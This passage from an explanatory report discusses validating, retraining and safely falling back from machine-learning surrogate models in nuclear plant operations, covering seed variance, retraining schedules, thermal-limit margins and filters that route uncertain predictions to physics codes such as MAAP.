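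A model's test results can vary between training runs even when the data are identical. Jeong and colleagues trained the same network four times on the same simulated accidents, using different random seeds. They counted a test scenario as a failure if the network's predictions were less accurate than simply predicting each quantity's average. The failure rate averaged 3.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points across the four networks.

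Before replacing the old version, a plant can train a few copies of the new one from different starting points and check whether their forecasts for the coming cycle agree. It can also run the old and new versions on the same past cases and investigate any large differences, and repeat the forward test on the cycle that has just ended, using a copy trained without that cycle. The old version should then keep running in the background through the next cycle so that the plant can tell whether retraining helped.

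Before retraining, engineers should also remove readings that the probe has shown to be wrong, such as those at Limerick, and record why.

The right retraining schedule depends on the task. Saxena and colleagues assumed that a pump monitor stays current for six to eight months unless the plant does major maintenance or an upgrade. A core designer's forecast has to stay accurate for the whole cycle, so retraining the model halfway through is too late to help with that core.

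### Falling back on physics

The natural fallback for a core designer is the simulator's offline value with the wider margin the plant used before. In the thermal limit study, that would roughly double the margin, from 0.045 to 0.092.

The designer has to make this choice before the crew loads the fuel. If the model proves wrong mid-cycle, operators can move control rods or reduce power, but they can't redesign the core. An owner could therefore start with a margin between the two, say 0.07, and narrow it only after the saved forecasts for several cycles have proved accurate. Engineers should also keep running the old method every cycle, as a baseline and so that they still know how to use it.

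The fallback is simpler for a network that replaces a failed detector's reading. Operators discard the estimate and treat the detector as out of service under the existing rules for missing detectors.

A cautious filter can send many cases to the fallback. Jeong and colleagues built a network that imitates MAAP, a slower physics program for severe accidents. They accepted a prediction only if its distance from the training data fell below a threshold, and otherwise sent the scenario to MAAP. Across 550 test scenarios, they accepted about 37% of the predictions, and none of those failed. But they sent the other 63% to MAAP to avoid failures in about 4% of cases. They chose the threshold by comparing several options on the same scenarios, so it may let some failures through on new ones.

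A BWR plant runs its core simulator anyway, so falling back on it takes no extra computing. The losses are in fuel and flexibility, and they can be large even if the filter rejects few predictions. The core's margin has to cover the worst day of the cycle, so a single rejected prediction on a day close to the limit may force the designer to use the wider margin.
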